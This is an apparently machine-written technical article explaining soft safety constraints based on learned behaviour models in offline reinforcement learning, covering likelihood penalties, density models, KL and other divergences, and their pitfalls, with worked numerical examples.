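# Soft safety constraints in reinforcement learning from learned models of behaviour

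## What is a soft safety constraint based on a behaviour model?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn it as much numerical reward as possible. A soft safety constraint based on a behaviour model is one way to keep the agent's behaviour close to what people already accept. Engineers collect records of how someone competent does the job, fit a statistical model to them, and reduce the agent's reward whenever it picks an action that the model rates as improbable. The constraint is soft because it penalises improbable actions but does not forbid them. Versions exist for factory controllers, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language models.

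### One controller and one technician

The Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine, illustrates the basic terms. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*. A team largely from Siemens wrote it to be as hard to run as a gas or wind turbine without copying any real one. The *state* is the machine's whole situation at a given moment. The agent sees only part of it: three settings called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100; a setpoint, which stands for an outside demand such as the load on a power plant; and two readings, consumption and fatigue (wear). An *action* is a proposed change to the three settings, of at most 1 point for velocity, 10 for gain and about 5.75 for shift. After each step the agent receives a *reward* equal to minus consumption minus three times fatigue, so a consumption of 40 and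 a fatigue of 10 give −70. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent sees into an action, and the learned policy, written π, is the one that training adjusts.

*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives a chemical plant as an alternative example for readers unfamiliar with turbines. Velocity corresponds to the flow of reagent, gain to the temperature of the reactor, and shift to the mixture of the catalyst.

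The machine is hard to control for two reasons. Changes to velocity and gain that lower the operating cost tend to raise fatigue, and the operating cost takes five to nine steps to affect the consumption reading, so the harm from a bad action doesn't show immediately. Trial and error on real equipment like this is expensive, and its results can be erratic. Gu and colleagues trained fifty agents with each of three algorithms on the simulator, using a reward they designed themselves. With two of the algorithms, some runs succeeded and others failed outright. One failed agent drove the output to 100 when the target was 70.

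This is why *offline* reinforcement learning is appealing. The agent learns from a fixed set of past records and performs no experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons: a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. For the Industrial Benchmark, each record holds the controller's observation, its action, the next observation, and the reward.

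In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) generate the records with a simple rule that pushes velocity, gain and shift back towards 50, plus 33% randomness. They compare the rule to a human technician who keeps the machine in a small familiar region. The technician, who produces the records, is called the *demonstrator*. A *behaviour model*, written π_β, is fitted to these records and gives every action in every state a *likelihood*, meaning a probability or a probability density. When gain is at 65, the technician usually lowers it, so the model gives lowering it a high likelihood and raising it a low one. The model's *support* is the set of actions whose likelihood exceeds zero, or some stated threshold.

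### Forbidding, pricing and marking out a region

The strictest way to impose safety is a *hard constraint*, a condition that every admissible policy must meet even if meeting it lowers reward. Najib and colleagues build one into the controller. Suppose engineers want to keep gain between 30 and 70, and it is now 65. An action of +1, the largest possible increase, would take it to 75. Their method calculates which actions keep the next value within bounds, in this case −1 to +0.5, and rescales the controller's whole output range to fit that interval. A raw output of +1 becomes +0.5, which takes gain to 70. The rescaling also changes outputs that were already safe, so a raw output of 0 becomes −0.25. The method needs an exact linear rule for how actions change the constrained quantity, which exists for gain but not for fatigue.

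Where no such rule exists, researchers usually use a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a separate *cost* function for whatever the designers want to limit. The agent maximises the reward but has to keep the costs within limits, as OpenAI's *Safety Gym* describes it. The limit usually applies to the expected total cost over an episode, a formulation that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the most popular.

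The word "expected" has caused some confusion about what *soft* means. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use the example "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to every run, while what they call a soft constraint applies it only to the average. Nine runs at 2 units and one at 10 average 2.8, so they satisfy the soft constraint but violate the hard one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, use the word the same way, and object that a limit on the average still allows dangerous individual runs. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adopts the average limit because it leaves more policies to search through, some of which get more reward.

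An average limit still has no price list, though. A policy that exceeds it is inadmissible, however much reward it brings in. The soft constraint of the behaviour-model literature is a penalty that the agent may choose to pay:

penalised reward = reward − λ × penalty

Here λ is the *weight*, and the penalty grows as the behaviour model's likelihood for the action falls. Suppose the reward for running the turbine is −70 per step, and the agent finds an unusual action that would cut consumption to 30 and fatigue to 8, raising the reward by 16 to −54. If the penalty for this action is 2 and the weight is 5, the weighted penalty is 10, so the agent takes the action. With a weight of 10, the weighted penalty is 20 and the agent does not take it, even though the turbine is the same. A penalty that varies with likelihood everywhere, even among the technician's ordinary actions, is called a *graded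 penalty*.

Najib and colleagues think it is wrong to weigh safety against performance through an adjustable number, which they write "appears counter-intuitive for safety-critical applications". They prefer a *threshold penalty*, which is zero for every action whose likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold, ε, and large for actions outside this safe region. Reward alone then determines which of the safe actions the policy prefers. For example, lowering the gain by 4 or by 6 might both be ordinary for the technician, in which case neither is penalised.

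The argument has some formal support as an objection to trading. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that, given two reward functions and a policy that is optimal for each under the same constraints, there may be no single penalty function that makes both policies optimal without the constraints. Part of the reason is that an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, while some constrained problems have only random ones. For example, a controller may be able to use exactly its energy limit only by mixing a low-energy action with a high-energy one. A penalty tuned for one task can therefore be wrong for the next.

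The objection to trading safety for reward only partly supports the proposed remedy. Najib and colleagues train on a loss function that multiplies the threshold penalty by a weight and adds it to the negative of the reward. Unlike the trade-off version, this penalty involves no trade inside the region. Outside the region, the weight sets the rate of the trade, and a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty. They also don't compare the two kinds of penalty directly. They test the trade-off version only in a small navigation grid and the threshold version only on the Industrial Benchmark, so the case against trading rests on intuition, though many plant engineers would probably share it.

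People sometimes also want an agent to be able to trade a constraint against other goals. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) opens with a driver who must decide whether to break the speed limit in an emergency, and most people would not want a car that is incapable of it. Gaurav and colleagues add that where chance plays a part, designers can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so a strict ban may leave no admissible policy. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) sorts cases by how serious a violation is. Hard limits suit collisions or voltage limits, where a single breach is catastrophic, provided that accurate models exist and the operators can accept cautious behaviour. Soft limits suit preferences, and breaches from which the system can recover. A technician's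 habits look more like preferences than physical limits, which is a decent reason both to penalise departures from them rather than forbid them and to avoid relying on that penalty in place of a pressure valve.

### Unknown actions and harmful actions

"Safety" in these papers covers two aims that are easily confused: avoiding actions whose consequences the agent cannot estimate from its data, and avoiding harm.

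The estimation problem comes from the way offline agents learn. The agent estimates a *value* for each action, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. The technician's records correct the estimates for the actions they contain. The agent has to extrapolate for all other actions, and some of those estimates will be far too high. Because it looks for the highest value, it will pick the overestimated actions. An agent learning online would try such an action, get less reward than it estimated and revise the estimate, but an offline agent can't discover the error until engineers install it on the turbine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the central danger of the offline setting.

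One remedy is pessimism, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains as the reverse of the usual online approach. Online algorithms inflate the value of poorly known actions so that the agent will explore them, while pessimistic offline algorithms deflate it. The resulting policy avoids actions that are rare or absent in the data, whether or not they are dangerous, and even if one of them would be the best action available. A penalty for leaving the behaviour model's support has the same effect through a different mechanism.

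Harm is a separate quantity, and work that takes it seriously gives it a separate term. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, set the two side by side in one formula. With the symbol for the last limit changed to d, it reads:

maximise E[V_r(π)], subject to E[V_c(π)] ≤ κ and D(π‖π_β) ≤ d

V_r is the total reward expected from the policy, and V_c is the total expected cost. The limit κ restricts harm, while d restricts the distance D between the learned policy and the behaviour policy to contain errors in the value estimates. The formula needs both limits because the records in this setting contain unsafe runs as well as safe ones, so a policy could stay close to the data and still cause harm. Zheng and colleagues write the problem in the same form. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*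 (2026) also supports a separate limit on harm. It proposes adding an explicit harm penalty to existing offline algorithms, including some designed to be cautious about actions outside the data, and this penalty would be redundant if that caution already prevented harm.

A penalty based on a behaviour model can miss harmful actions and fall on harmless ones. Suppose a technician damages the turbine's blades by running it too hot at the end of every shift. The data cover this action well, so the model gives it a high likelihood and the penalty is small or zero. An emergency shutdown that nobody has ever needed is harmless, but it receives the full penalty because it is absent from the data.

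Most offline reinforcement learning serves the estimation aim, even when researchers call it safety. Najib and colleagues say explicitly that safety should guard against the exploitation of inaccurate models where data are scarce. A behaviour penalty can also serve the harm aim, but only if we also assume that what the demonstrator commonly does is acceptable. That assumption is plausible for a trained technician who is performing well, but much less so for a plant's unsorted logs.

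### Measuring distance with KL divergence

The distance D in the formula is most often the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. In a given state it is the average, over the learned policy's own actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the learned policy gives the action and the probability that the behaviour model gives it:

D_KL(π‖π_β) = Σ_a π(a) × ln[π(a) / π_β(a)]

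With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Suppose a state has two possible actions, and a technician lowers the gain 90% of the time and raises it 10% of the time. A learned policy that takes each action half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.294 + 0.805, which is 0.511 nats. The divergences of other policies in the same state are as follows.

| How often the learned policy raises the gain | KL divergence from the technician (nats) |
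|---|---|
| never | 0.105 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.044 |
| 50% | 0.511 |
| always | 2.303 |

Doubling the rate of the rare action from 10% to 20% incurs a very small penalty, while always taking it incurs a large one. A policy that never takes the rare action is also penalised, because it too differs from the technician. If the technician's probability of raising the gain were exactly zero, any policy that ever raised it would have an infinite divergence, so the soft penalty would act as a hard constraint on that action. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the technician's actions instead of the learned policy's changes the 0.511 to 0.368.

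### Scoring actions or inferring a hidden cost

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* also learns soft constraints from demonstrations, but it infers them from what the demonstrators are trying to achieve. Suppose motorists keep to 50 km/h on an empty road. A likelihood model penalises driving at 70 because it is rare there. The inverse method starts from what the motorists want, such as an early arrival, and infers a hidden penalty that would explain why they don't drive faster. Glazier and colleagues do this by finding the penalties that, once subtracted from the known reward, make the demonstrations most probable. A designer can then apply the penalty for speeding to another road or weigh it against an emergency. The inverse method requires more assumptions, however. Gaurav and colleagues assume that the reward is known, since it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone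 is obeying a constraint or pursuing a goal. Lindner and colleagues drop that assumption, but need demonstrators who share the same constraints. Scoring by rarity needs neither, but it produces false alarms. For example, motorists also seldom drive at 20 km/h on that road, though no rule forbids it. Glazier and colleagues criticise a 2018 method by Wu and Lin, which counts how often demonstrators take each action, as likely to find many constraints that are not real. Some work combines features of both approaches. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, place their work in the inverse family, yet they recover no cost function and judge a state's safety by how probably it belongs among the demonstrated ones.

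## How is the behaviour model learned, and what does its likelihood measure?

Engineers usually fit a behaviour model by *behaviour cloning*, which turns the records into a prediction exercise: given the state, predict what the demonstrator did. The exercise needs no reward function. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, name *maximum likelihood* as the most common way to do the fitting. It chooses the model's parameters to make this total as large as possible over all the recorded pairs of state and action:

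Σ ln π_β(a|s)

Suppose that in one state the technician lowered the gain nine times and raised it once. A model that gives lowering the probability p has a total log-likelihood of 9 ln p + ln(1 − p). This is −6.93 for p = 0.5, −4.41 for p = 0.7 and −3.25 for p = 0.9. The last value is the maximum, so the best fit reproduces the recorded frequencies. A model with p = 0.999 gets −6.92, about the same as p = 0.5, because it gives the one raise a probability of only 0.001, which contributes −6.91 to the total.

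Real states rarely repeat exactly, so engineers train a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a distribution over actions. The behaviour the model can represent depends on the kind of distribution they choose.

### A single bell curve

The simplest choice for continuous actions is a Gaussian. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each state, and the log-likelihood of an action is

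ln π_β(a|s) = −½ ln(2π) − ln σ − (a − μ)² / (2σ²)

Najib and colleagues use this model for their threshold penalty. They give each controller setting its own σ and include no correlation between settings, so the model cannot represent a technician who raises the velocity only when lowering the gain.

A Gaussian has only one peak, so it fits poorly when people have two good ways of doing something. Suppose drivers meet an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half pass about 1 metre to the left of its centre and half about 1 metre to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each group. Their average position is the centre of the obstacle, so the maximum-likelihood Gaussian peaks there, with a standard deviation of 1.02 metres. It gives a density of 0.39 per metre to driving into the obstacle and 0.24 to either of the routes that people take. In the drivers' actual distribution,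 the centre is more than 100,000 times less likely than either route. A penalty for actions that are unlikely under the Gaussian would therefore pull the car towards the obstacle.

### Models with several peaks

A *conditional variational autoencoder* adds a hidden variable z, which the model draws at random before it chooses an action. In the obstacle example, some values of z could stand for "left" and others for "right". A network called the decoder turns z and the state into a distribution over actions, and another, the encoder, estimates which values of z could have produced a recorded action. The exact likelihood requires an average over every possible z, which is usually too expensive to compute, so engineers maximise a lower bound on it:

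ln π_β(a|s) ≥ E_q[ln p(a|z,s)] − KL(q(z|a,s)‖p(z|s))

The expression on the right increases when the model reconstructs the action more accurately from z, and decreases when z carries more information about the action. The gap between the two sides depends on the encoder. In a simplified version of the obstacle example, z has only two values, each with probability one half. For a car 1 metre to the left, the true log-density is almost exactly 0. An encoder that correctly infers "left" gives 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, so the bound is exact. An encoder that does not distinguish left from right gives −24.3, which makes an ordinary manoeuvre appear extremely unlikely.

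*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound in its method, SPOT, which penalises actions with a low log-likelihood. Averaging over several draws of z tightens the bound, but results were similar with one, five and ten draws, and SPOT uses one. SPOT also halves the KL term when training the autoencoder, so the expression can exceed the log-likelihood. For the car on the left, it would be 0.34 instead of 0.

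A *diffusion model* is trained by adding a known amount of random noise to recorded actions and having a network predict the noise from the result. Scoring a new action means adding noise in the same way and measuring the network's error. A small error suggests that the action resembles the recorded ones. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats this error as an approximation to the negative log-likelihood. The approximation is loose, because the full bound for a diffusion model weights the noise levels differently and includes further terms. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead has the network reconstruct the original action from the noisy one. It uses the distance between the original and the reconstruction as a score of unfamiliarity, and does not claim that this score is a likelihood.

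A *flow model* learns a velocity field that carries random noise smoothly to actions. To score an action, engineers trace it back to the noise it came from, take the known density of that noise, and correct for how much the flow stretched or squeezed the space. This gives the action's actual density under the model, up to numerical integration error.

With a finite list of actions, none of this is necessary, because the network can output a probability for each action directly. Gao and colleagues include such a case, a grid in which the agent can only move right or down. Language models do the same with *tokens*, the words and fragments of words they build text from. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sequence has a probability of 0.01, or a log-probability of −4.61 nats. These are the model's exact probabilities, but they can still be wrong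 about the demonstrator. Such networks almost never output exactly zero, and a Gaussian density is never zero, so in practice the support has to be defined by a threshold.

### Which model works best?

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the continuous models on a problem with a known density, in which a single state has two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters at the corners of a square. The Gaussian peaked in the empty centre, as in the obstacle example. The autoencoder found the four clusters but also produced a noticeable number of actions outside them, and its likelihood bound was far from the true density. A diffusion model with 50 denoising steps generated realistic actions, but its bound hardly separated the clusters from the gaps. The flow model generated actions and estimated their likelihood well with 10 integration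 steps, but with 3 it also failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar regions. A model that imitates behaviour well can therefore still estimate likelihood poorly, which makes it unreliable for a behaviour penalty based on that estimate.

A more practical test is to swap the model inside a complete algorithm and compare how well the trained agents perform. Wu and colleagues did this for SPOT, replacing the autoencoder with a Gaussian. They tested both versions on simulated robots, some that walk and a four-legged one that has to find its way through mazes, with five training runs for the Gaussian and ten for the autoencoder. The table shows the sums of the normalised scores, where higher is better. "Medium" records come from a mediocre controller, "medium-expert" records combine these with records from an expert one, and "medium-replay" records cover a controller's whole training until it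 reached a mediocre level.

| Records | Gaussian | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, medium (3 datasets) | 235.4 | 230.8 |
| Walking, medium-replay (3) | 242.1 | 244.0 |
| Walking, medium-expert (3) | 262.8 | 298.2 |
| Mazes (6) | 295.8 | 359.6 |

The Gaussian lowered the total by about 4% for walking and 18% for the mazes, although it did better on three of the fifteen datasets. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the Gaussian's inability to fit complex distributions. The walking results support this fairly well, since the entire drop comes from the medium-expert records, where two controllers may act quite differently in the same state. But the medium-replay records also mix many versions of a controller, and the drop there was almost zero. Perhaps successive versions of one controller are similar enough for a single broad curve to cover them.

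Other evidence points the opposite way. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, made the same swap in their own algorithm on the nine walking datasets. The Gaussian and the autoencoder performed similarly on most of them, but the autoencoder did clearly worse on two. To find out why, they added random noise to recorded actions and compared the log-likelihoods before and after. The Gaussian's fell as they should, but the autoencoder's stayed too high for actions that were plainly unlike the recorded ones. A loose lower bound would make the log-likelihoods too low, so the fault is probably in the autoencoder's distribution itself.

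Gao and colleagues found that a diffusion model beat an autoencoder in most of their tasks when they combined each with SPOT's penalty. This seems to conflict with the poor diffusion bound that Chae and colleagues observed. But Gao and colleagues used the simpler denoising error as the score, and they measured the trained agent's performance without checking the densities against known true values. A crude score may be good enough to keep an agent close to the recorded behaviour without being an accurate likelihood. The flow model has the best direct evidence of accurate density estimation, but only from one artificial problem with a single state.

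### Density and probability

For continuous actions, the model outputs a *density*, which is a probability per unit of action. The probability of any exact value, such as lowering the gain by 4.000 points, is zero. Only a range of values can have a positive probability, which is roughly the density multiplied by the width of the range. A density can exceed 1, and it changes with the units used to measure the action.

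Suppose the technician's changes to the gain have a standard deviation of 2 points. The density at the mean is then 0.20 per point, and the log-density is −1.61. On the controller's scale from −1 to +1, where 1 stands for 10 points, the same changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, a density at the mean of 1.99 and a log-density of +0.69. Every log-density rises by ln 10, or 2.30, although the technician's behaviour is the same. Rescaling six settings in this way would add 13.8 to their joint log-density.

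With a graded penalty, changing the units does not alter the difference in penalty between actions. An action two standard deviations from the mean has a log-density 2 nats below the peak in either unit. In a KL divergence the constants cancel, because the learned policy's density changes by the same factor. However, if engineers subtract the raw log-density penalty from the reward at every step and the agent can end the episode early, the constant accumulates and changes the agent's incentive to finish.

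The range of actions that a fixed log-density threshold permits depends on the units used to measure them. If engineers penalise every action with a log-density below −3, the technician's permitted range is 3.3 points either side of the mean when the engineers measure actions in points, and 5.4 points when they use the controller's scale. A threshold copied from one project to another can therefore permit a very different range.

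The same problem arises between states, even when the units don't change. In a state where the technician's changes have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 2, the density at the mean is 0.04. A threshold of 0.05 would penalise every action in that state, even the most typical one.

Najib and colleagues avoid both difficulties by leaving out the part of the Gaussian formula that depends on units. Their score for a single setting is exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²)), which is 1 at the mean and 0.14 at two standard deviations, whatever the units or the spread. They take the geometric mean over the settings so that one extreme setting can pull the score down. If two settings are at their means and a third is three standard deviations away, the geometric mean is 0.22, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.67. Chae and colleagues keep the density but derive the threshold from the densities of the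 recorded actions, so the threshold changes with the units.

### Variety and ignorance

A low likelihood can come from the demonstrator's habits or from a lack of data. Researchers call the natural variety in someone's actions *aleatoric* uncertainty, and uncertainty due to missing data *epistemic*. More records of the same kind would reduce the second but not the first. A single likelihood doesn't separate them. In the gain example, a log-density of −3.2 could describe any of these cases:

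- The technician's actions vary widely in this state, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the action is the most typical one.
- The technician is consistent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the action is an unusual 3.6 points from the mean.
- The records contain nothing like this state, and the model has spread its density widely for that reason.

An engineer would probably want to allow the action in the first case, penalise it in the second, and hand control to a person or a fallback system in the third, but can't tell from the number which response is right.

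The third case also assumes that the model's spread widens where data are missing, but with ordinary neural networks it may narrow instead. Rudner and colleagues fitted a Gaussian network to demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door, a task with a 39-dimensional state. The predicted spread was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. Maximum likelihood fits the network only to recorded states, so nothing keeps the spread wide elsewhere. If σ falls from 2 points to 0.1, the penalty for deviating by 1 point from the predicted mean rises from 0.125 nats to 50, even though the mean is little more than a guess where data are missing.

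A *Gaussian process* avoided the collapse in their tests. It predicts by comparing a new state with the recorded ones, so the spread of its predictions grows when none of them are close. This describes missing data better, but it also gives neighbouring actions nearly equal likelihoods, so the penalty does little to favour one over another. Wang and colleagues handle missing data more directly by training a second diffusion model on the recorded states alone, so unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions get separate scores.

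### Scoring data unlike the records

The largest body of evidence on whether density models recognise unfamiliar, or *out-of-distribution*, data comes from images, and it is discouraging. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes flow models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) or CelebA (celebrity faces). Both gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images of the kind they were trained on. The effect is strongest when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones.

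The problem persists in newer models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, can also fail badly. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, call the likelihoods of deep generative models "notoriously unreliable" for this purpose. They instead use a flow model to turn each image back into noise, and test whether the result looks like typical noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other corrections, including ratios between two models' likelihoods, but objects that most of them still reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers.

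A better fit wouldn't necessarily help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this with a one-dimensional example, in which familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. If we draw one value from each and guess that the one less likely under the model is unfamiliar, a perfect model of the familiar data gives the right answer about 85% of the time. A badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, gives the right answer about 92% of the time. The perfect model does worse because it assigns −2 and +2 the same likelihood, although the unfamiliar data lie mostly on the right. Likelihood measures how common something is among the records, but recognising a particular kind of unfamiliar data also depends on where that data lies.

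It is uncertain how much of this carries over to actions. The problem arises in images partly because they have many dimensions. In a 100-dimensional Gaussian, the centre has a log-density about 50 nats above that of a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near it, so an unfamiliar but bland input can get a very high score. In three dimensions the difference is only 1.5 nats. The problem should therefore be smaller for a controller with three settings than for an image model, but Han and colleagues found inflated scores for noisy robot actions, so low dimension does not guarantee reliable scores.

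### Records from several people

Offline records often have mixed origins. Han and colleagues list random exploration, several tasks combined, different sources, and logs from agents that were still learning. In each state, a model fitted to such records approximates the average behaviour of all the agents that produced them, weighted by how often each agent appears in that state, so it doesn't describe any single agent.

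As with the overheated turbine, a harmful action can look ordinary, and in mixed records one person's habit may be enough to make it look that way. Suppose one driver in ten always passes cyclists with half a metre to spare, and another leaves two metres on one pass in five. If all ten contribute equally, the model gives the dangerous pass a likelihood of 10% and the generous one 2%, so a threshold of 5% penalises only the generous pass. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) makes a similar point about diffusion and flow models, which, when they fit the data faithfully, reproduce both reliable and unreliable ways of acting, including some that earned a high reward only by luck. A more accurate behaviour model doesn't fix this, because it also copies the bad habits more accurately.

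Accidental actions also widen the range of actions the model accepts. Suppose a technician never changes the gain in a certain state, but a faulty control replaces one action in three with a random change between −10 and +10 points. A Gaussian fitted to these records has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Najib and colleagues deliberately make their score more permissive where the recorded actions vary. This is sensible if the technician chose to vary them, but here the faulty control caused the variation.

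Mixing people's records can even make a sequence that none of them performed look ordinary. For example, half the drivers might brake early and take a corner tightly, while the other half brake late and take it wide. If the recorded state leaves out the car's speed, the model gives each choice a probability of 50% at each step. Braking late and then turning tightly therefore gets a likelihood of 25%, the same as each of the two combinations that drivers actually used. Adding speed to the state would remove the error in this case, because speed would indicate which kind of braking came before the turn.

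## What happens when every unlikely action is penalised?

A graded penalty affects the agent's choice even between two actions that the demonstrator takes every day. The main formulas differ in how fast the penalty grows as an action becomes less likely, and in whether it has an upper limit. If the penalty is capped, a large enough reward can outweigh it for any action.

### Squared distance

The simplest graded penalty is the squared distance between the agent's action a and the action μ that the behaviour model predicts:

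penalty = (a − μ)²

The penalty's slope is 2(a − μ), which is zero at the predicted action and grows in proportion to the distance from it. On a controller's scale from −1 to +1, the penalty is 0.01 for an action 0.1 from the prediction and 0.16 for one 0.4 away, so small departures are barely penalised. The penalty has no limit in principle, but two actions on this scale can be at most 2 apart, so it can't exceed 4 for a single setting, as Fujimoto and Gu (2021) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

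Najib and colleagues show the effect of such a penalty in their navigation grid. The reward is highest at (3, 6) and falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The demonstrator ignores that point and heads for the nearer of two other destinations, (2.5, 2.5) and (7.5, 7.5), with 10% random moves. The training loss multiplies the reward by λ and the deviation from the demonstrator by 1 − λ, so here a larger λ weakens the penalty. With λ at 0, the agent only imitates the demonstrator. With λ at 0.4, it mostly follows the demonstrator, with slight changes of direction, and still converges on the two demonstrated destinations. As λ rises further, the policy gradually shifts towards the point with the highest reward.

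In this example, an agent that imitates the demonstrator by settling at either demonstrated destination gives up more than 90% of the available reward, because the reward formula gives those destinations only about 6% and 0.7% of the maximum. Najib and colleagues nevertheless keep λ at 0.4 for their later experiments on the grid. They present the results as maps of the agent's movements, without scores, so the example shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. They also describe the deviation as a mean-squared error, but their formula uses the plain distance. With the plain distance, the penalty rises as steeply near the demonstrator's action as far from it, whereas a squared error would barely penalise small departures.

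### Negative log-likelihood

Squared distance ignores how much the demonstrator's actions vary. The *negative log-likelihood* takes this into account:

penalty = −ln π_β(a|s)

The slope of the penalty is −1/p, where p is the action's likelihood. Each halving of the likelihood adds 0.69 nats to the penalty, whether from 80% to 40% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the penalty rises without limit as the likelihood approaches zero.

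For a Gaussian model, this penalty equals (a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus terms that don't depend on the action. Squared distance is therefore the special case in which the demonstrator is equally consistent in every state. If the technician's changes to the gain have a standard deviation of 2 points, a change 4 points from the mean adds 2 nats, compared with 0.08 nats if the standard deviation is 10 points.

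The slope is now (a − μ)/σ², so a model with too small a spread produces an extremely steep penalty. Rudner and colleagues isolated this effect by fixing a behaviour model's predicted actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and reducing only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. At a distance of 0.1 from the prediction, that change raises the slope from 10 to 100. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the training updates exploded, learning became unstable, and performance dropped or collapsed, despite good predictions of the demonstrator's typical action.

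### KL divergence and the entropy term

KL divergence contains the negative log-likelihood. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the definition splits into two parts:

D_KL(π‖π_β) = E_π[−ln π_β(a|s)] − H(π)

The first part is the average negative log-likelihood of the learned policy's actions. The second, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how varied its actions are. For the technician who lowers the gain 90% of the time and raises it 10%, the parts are as follows.

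| How often the learned policy raises the gain | Average negative log-likelihood | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| always | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

An agent minimises KL divergence by copying the technician's mixture of actions, but it minimises negative log-likelihood by never raising the gain. If engineers drop the entropy term, the agent will learn to take the most common action every time, even when no reward is at stake.

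The two penalties also differ for small departures from the technician's own mixture. Moving from 10% to 11% raises the KL divergence by only 0.0005 nats but the average negative log-likelihood by 0.022 nats, because the KL divergence is flat around that mixture while the average negative log-likelihood rises at a constant rate.

Keeping the entropy term can be a disadvantage. In the obstacle example, a car that always passes on the left is penalised by 0.693 nats of KL divergence, even though drivers routinely pass on that side. Without the entropy term, every mixture of left and right receives the same penalty, so the car can settle on one side without increasing its penalty.

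With continuous actions, the entropy falls without limit as a policy concentrates on a single value, so a policy with no randomness has an infinite KL divergence. Algorithms that train such *deterministic* policies have to leave out the entropy term. SPOT, the method that scores actions with an autoencoder, does this by default. Wu and colleagues also built versions with random policies. Without an entropy term, the spread of the policy soon shrank to almost zero, as expected when nothing in the objective favours variety.

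Restoring the entropy term made surprisingly little difference. The random version totalled 722.8 without it and 695.0 with it on the walking robots, and 154.8 without it and 197.2 with it on the mazes. The deterministic version did better on both, scoring 773.0 on the robots and 359.6 on the mazes. The comparison tests a KL penalty only approximately, because the two terms add up to one only when their weights are equal, and the entropy term's weight was adjusted automatically on its own. Wu and colleagues attribute the deterministic version's advantage mainly to its underlying algorithm, TD3, which adds random noise to actions when it estimates future value and so limits the effect of a single overestimate.

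### Chi-squared divergence and total variation

Two other measures show how much the choice of formula matters for very rare actions:

χ²(π‖π_β) = Σ_a (π(a) − π_β(a))² / π_β(a)

TV(π, π_β) = ½ Σ_a |π(a) − π_β(a)|

*Chi-squared divergence* divides by the behaviour model's probability, so its slope for an action, 2(π(a) − π_β(a))/π_β(a), becomes very steep when that probability is small. *Total variation* has a constant slope, so shifting one percentage point of probability from an action the policy underuses to one it overuses adds 0.01 to the penalty, however rare the second action is. The table gives the penalties for a policy that always takes the same action.

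| How often the technician takes that action | KL divergence | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 999 | 0.999 |
| never | infinite | infinite | 1 |

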